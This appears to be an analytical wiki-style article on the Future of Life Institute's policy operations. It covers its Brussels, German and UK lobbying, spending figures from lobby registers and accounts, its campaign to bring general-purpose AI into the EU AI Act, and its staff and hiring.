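In 2022 FLI spent 10% of the budget for its own activities on staff for lobbying the EU, and 5% on staff for lobbying in the US. Its staff list for that year has three policy researchers and an EU representative, but nobody whose title mentions state governments, unions or religious groups. The 2026 team page looks more like a political campaign's, and much of it is about the US. Hashad and Alexandra Tsalidis, a former policy researcher, work on state governments. Wes McEnany is "labor outreach and coalition builder", and Brian Boyd is the US faith liaison. David Atkinson was listed as "litigation strategist" in May and as "legal strategist" by July.

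These jobs suggest that FLI no longer expects to win just by advising officials. A likely reason is that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in 2024, even though AI experts, unions and well-known artists had supported it alongside FLI. FLI took the size of that coalition as a sign that a similar law would pass eventually, and it has since hired people to build coalitions. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026, which involved unions and faith groups, is the kind of work one would expect from them. FLI hasn't given this explanation, and a job title doesn't show how much influence or money a person has.

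FLI now has a representative in Korea, an adviser on the Middle East, a UK policy lead and a UN engagement lead. In April 2026, the website menu on FLI's *Cookie Policy (CA)* page listed "Promoting a Global AI Agreement" among the policy team's recent projects. An international agreement needs support from governments well beyond Washington and Brussels, so these posts make sense even if only one person holds each.

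FLI's spending on marketing and communications has grown much faster than its staff. It rose from $0.96 million in 2023 to $1.86 million in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute accounts for those years, and reached $5.79 million in 2025, more than FLI's entire payroll that year. From 2023 to 2025, marketing spending grew sixfold while payroll nearly doubled.

A larger communications team explains very little of this, since the team had about five people in 2024 and has six now, and the accounts list salaries separately. The money must have gone mostly to outsiders, probably for advertising and paid content, but the accounts don't break it down. The US campaign that FLI announced in February 2026 could cost up to $8 million, more than FLI spent on all its marketing in 2025.

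## What does the institute have in Brussels and elsewhere in Europe?

FLI has a small lobbying team in Brussels, a policy lead for the UK, and a global policy director who started as its European policy director. It began work in Brussels in May 2021, a few weeks after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. In June it joined the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence the EU's institutions. It joined the German lobby register on 31 January 2022.

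The European team was then two people, Mark Brakel and the policy researcher Risto Uuk. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that opened on the day of the German registration, they said their priorities were a stronger AI Act and a treaty on autonomous weapons. They chose the AI Act because it was the first AI law from any major regulator and could influence other regulators. They also thought very few people in Brussels were working on the long-term risks of AI, so a small team could make a difference.

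### Brakel and Uuk

Brakel is a former Dutch diplomat who served at the embassy in Iraq and worked on Middle East policy in The Hague. He was FLI's director of European policy in January 2022, but its staff list for that year already names him as one of two directors of policy. By 2024 he was leading its work in the EU, the US and at the UN, according to WAICF's *Mark Brakel*, a conference profile. SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025) still listed him as "Director of Policy" in April 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Mark Brakel* now gives his title as "Global Director of Policy". The new title probably changed little, as he was already doing that job.

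Brakel's promotion suggests that FLI valued what it had learned in Brussels. The AI Act, which FLI had campaigned to strengthen, is binding law, while the California bill it backed was vetoed. His background also suits the work on a weapons treaty, which depends on persuading foreign ministries. He has briefed the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons and the German parliament's defence committee, according to AIDAQ's *Mark Brakel*. But his promotion doesn't show that Europe is FLI's top priority, since many of its newer policy jobs are about the US.

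Uuk previously worked for the World Economic Forum and researched trustworthy AI for the European Commission. FLI's website about the AI Act lists him as EU research lead, but he is now head of European policy and research. He works in Brussels, according to Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk*, and is also a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, where he studies the large-scale risks of general-purpose AI.

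His third role matters more for a lobbyist. Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk* lists him as a member of the Estonian government's AI advisory board, under the prime minister. Estonia votes on EU laws, and it was one of the countries the team had approached by January 2022. FLI discloses the position, and governments often take advice from campaigners, but the role gives Uuk access that the lobbying figures don't measure.

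### How big is the European operation?

FLI spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, according to its statement in the EU register, which Longterm Wiki checked in March 2026. The sum includes staff salaries and the fees of Dentons Global Advisors, a public affairs consultancy. FLI declared six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time staff, so on average they spent just over half their working time on the EU. None had a current pass to the European Parliament, though lobbyists can also enter as a member's guest.

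These figures may reflect some growth, because Longterm Wiki lists five lobbyists and 2.5 full-time equivalents, probably from an earlier version of the entry.

The EU is a modest part of FLI's policy work. Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) puts spending on policy research, outreach and advocacy at $5.3 million, and the EU figure is about 9% of that. The share would be higher if it included European work not aimed at EU institutions, such as lobbying national governments about weapons.

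*EU Policy Advocate/Lead*, a Future of Life Institute job advertisement from late 2025, lists four offices, in Brussels, London, Washington and Campbell, California. It describes FLI as largely virtual, with the whole team meeting in person twice a year. FLI paid only $165,523 in rent for all its offices in 2025, and its accounts mention one office lease plus co-working and other short-term space, so the Brussels office is probably a few desks in a shared building.

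### What is Future of Life Europe?

Less is known about Future of Life Europe, one of FLI's related organisations, than about the rest of FLI's European operation. FLI's audited accounts don't describe what it does. Its place and date of registration and the size of its staff, if any, are unconfirmed. If it is the Geneva body in Lightcone's 2022 tax return, its work is grantmaking.

Future of Life Europe probably doesn't run the Brussels office. Both lobby registers list the Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself, and the German one describes it as a 501(c)(3) with a California address. FLI's tax return for 2024 lists Brakel's salary. If FLI were paying Future of Life Europe to employ the Brussels staff, FLI's accounts should list the payments as transactions with a related organisation, but they list none.

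The job advertisement is less clear, because the job board lists the employer as "Future of Life Organizations". This looks like an umbrella name for recruitment, since FLI is the employer named in the advertisement itself. Most likely, the US body does the lobbying and Future of Life Europe makes grants or does very little, but only Future of Life Europe's filings could confirm this.

### Three lobbyists and zero euros

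FLI's entry for 2025 in the German Lobbyregister (version of 30 June 2026) names three people who lobby in person but declares no staff time or spending. This looks even stranger next to two earlier versions of the entry. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023) covers 2022, and its *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), from February 2026, covers 2024.

| Year | People named | Staff time | Spending | Laws or treaties named |
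|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Brakel, Hehir | 1 to 10 employees | €20,001–30,000 | AI Act, AI liability directive |
| 2024 | Brakel, Hehir, Tegmark | 0.08 FTE | €40,001–50,000 | Treaty on autonomous weapons |
| 2025 | Brakel, Hehir, Tegmark | 0.00 FTE | €0 | Treaty on autonomous weapons |

The zero for staff time could be true. The 2024 figure of 0.08 FTE is about 18 working days a year between three people, so German lobbying was never a large part of anyone's job. The register rounds to two decimal places, so a single day's work in 2025 would be recorded as zero. People can also stay on the list because they are authorised to lobby, even if they hardly do so that year.

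The spending figure of zero is much harder to believe, because FLI had a consultancy working for it in Germany that year. FTI Consulting declared in August 2025 that it was following the German debate on autonomous weapons for FLI and arranging meetings with members of parliament and ministry staff. Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines Abkommens über Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2025) lists two FTI employees working on this. FLI also states in its own entry that it lobbies partly through third parties. FTI's fees would normally count as lobbying costs, unless it worked for free or somebody else paid.

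The best guess is that FLI handed most of its German work to FTI and then left the fees out of its register entry, either by mistake or because it misunderstood the form. It filed the entry at 7.35 p.m. on 30 June 2026 and had updated the previous year's at 10.34 p.m. on the same date, so both seem to have been done at the last minute. FLI probably wasn't hiding anything, since FTI had already named it as a client in the same public register. Still, anyone adding up FLI's European lobbying spending from the registers would get too low a total for 2025.

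### Getting general-purpose AI into the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated AI mainly by its intended use. A program for sorting job applications, for example, counted as high-risk, and its maker would have had to meet strict requirements. This left a gap around general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which have no single intended use. Most of the duties would have fallen on companies that built products with a model, even if the fault lay in the model. FLI wanted the law to cover the models too.

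The team published a position paper, ran a website about the AI Act and wrote for the Brussels press. On the Act, it worked mainly with the EU institutions but also approached national governments, including those of Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands and France. Brakel and Uuk paid particular attention to countries about to hold the rotating presidency of the Council, because the presidency leads the negotiations between governments there. On autonomous weapons, they concentrated on national governments because the EU has little power over defence.

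The final law does cover general-purpose models, and it puts extra duties on the makers of models that pose "systemic risk". Uuk's profile credits him with contributing to these rules, and Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2023* (2025) describes FLI as "deeply involved" in advocacy on the Act. These are FLI's own claims, and an outsider can't easily separate its influence from everyone else's. FLI was certainly early, since Uuk was arguing in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, that more general systems could spread bias and other harms into many products. But the success of ChatGPT probably did more than any lobbyist to convince politicians that the law needed to cover such models.

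In June 2024, after the Act had passed, FLI's stated aim was still to regulate general-purpose models, according to Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024). A year later, its focus had narrowed to how the rules would work in practice. The EU was drawing up a code of practice to tell developers how they can comply with the Act, and FLI wanted the code to require checks by qualified, independent third parties, according to the Lobbyregister's entry of 30 June 2025. By February 2026, the weapons treaty was the only specific project left in FLI's German entry.

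### The EU AI Act Newsletter

Uuk's newsletter covers one European law and comes out every two weeks. It has over 50,000 subscribers, up from the 45,000 in his Tech Policy Press profile, while FLI's general newsletter has about 70,000. Uuk's newsletter had reached issue 101 by spring 2026, so it probably started in the first half of 2022.

The newsletter is mostly short summaries of other people's work. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* opens with reports from Politico and Euractiv on failed talks about delaying parts of the Act. It then covers an article about what the EU could learn from Anthropic's Mythos model, and a call by 35 organisations and researchers for the Commission to set up an overdue advisory forum. There is little open campaigning, but FLI has some influence over what readers think about because it chooses what to summarise. The issue also promotes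 FLI's AI Act Explorer, an online tool for reading the law and comparing its language versions.

The newsletter's main value to FLI is probably its reputation. An official or company lawyer who has relied on Uuk's summaries for years is more likely to answer his e-mail. The website, one of the top results in a search for the AI Act, helps FLI in a similar way. A visitor could mistake it for an official EU site because of its .eu address, but its "About us" page lists FLI as the owner and gives FLI's EU register number.

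That page also contains the claim that FLI "works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions". The text dates from when the AI Act was still a proposal. If it was accurate, FLI was consulting some of the companies it wanted to regulate. That is a sensible way to get technical details right, but it fits awkwardly with FLI's refusal to take their money.

### Politico on the Musk-backed lobbyists

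Politico profiled the Brussels team in late 2022, when it had three members. The article described a lobbying group backed by Elon Musk and linked to effective altruism, according to a summary by the news site news.am. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes preventing human extinction.

Some people worried that FLI's concern with unlikely threats would distract from more pressing problems. Politico also wrote that Musk's behaviour could make lawmakers nervous about talking to the group, and that it played on European fears of American and Chinese dominance in technology.

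Yet most agreed that the team was effective. FLI had been on the winning side of some arguments against Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner advised Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act. Zenner called the team "rather pragmatic" and praised its legal and technical knowledge, but also found it "sometimes a bit too worried about technology".

Zenner's view deserves some weight because he worked on the law and dealt with lobbyists from all sides. He also had reservations, so he wasn't doing a friend a favour. The team's record in Brussels doesn't give much support to the worry about distraction, though the worry is reasonable in principle. The team had backed a statement by European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, that dealt largely with bias and discrimination. It also campaigned against AI that manipulates people, which is not a remote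 danger.

FLI got much of what it wanted on manipulation. The Commission had proposed banning only "subliminal" techniques. Brakel thought this would leave loopholes, and Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, pushed for a broader ban. The ban in the final Act also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. FLI was less successful with the AI liability directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025.

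The Musk label was already out of date, because FLI opened its Brussels office in the year of Buterin's much larger gift. But Musk had also been one of FLI's outside advisers, so Politico had some reason to mention him.

### Recent hiring in Brussels and London

FLI's newer European jobs focus more on enforcing the AI Act than on changing it. The Brussels advertisement, which closed on 30 November 2025, offered €75,000 to €135,000 a year for someone with a law degree to lead FLI's work on enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI. The person would report to Uuk and support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those rules.

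Eliška Andrš may have filled that post. She is a lawyer who previously advised the Czech Supreme Court, and the Future of Life Institute's *Eliška Andrš* describes her work as AI Act enforcement. But her title is policy researcher, so FLI may have hired her separately. Another researcher, Tekla Emborg, joined after the 2024 staff list and left before the September 2026 team page. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tekla Emborg*, she studied how well European policies reduce the systemic risks of AI.

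In London, Oliver Ritchie is FLI's UK policy lead. He is a former Treasury official who led the team advising the chancellor on Covid-19 and later worked on AI policy at two research groups, GovAI and IAPS, according to Future of Life Institute's *Oliver Ritchie*. In October 2025, FLI was advertising for a UK policy advocate. A copy of the advertisement lists the duties as building support for a planned AI bill and working with the foreign ministry and the UK's AI Security Institute on international limits. A candidate hired as "lead" would also run FLI's whole UK strategy, so Ritchie presumably runs it now.

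In September 2026, only two of the 22 people in the policy department, Ritchie and Uuk, had Europe or a European country in their job titles. Others work on Europe part of the time, as Brakel and Hehir do in Germany. Even so, the specialist European team seems to have grown very little since 2022, while FLI's total staff has doubled.
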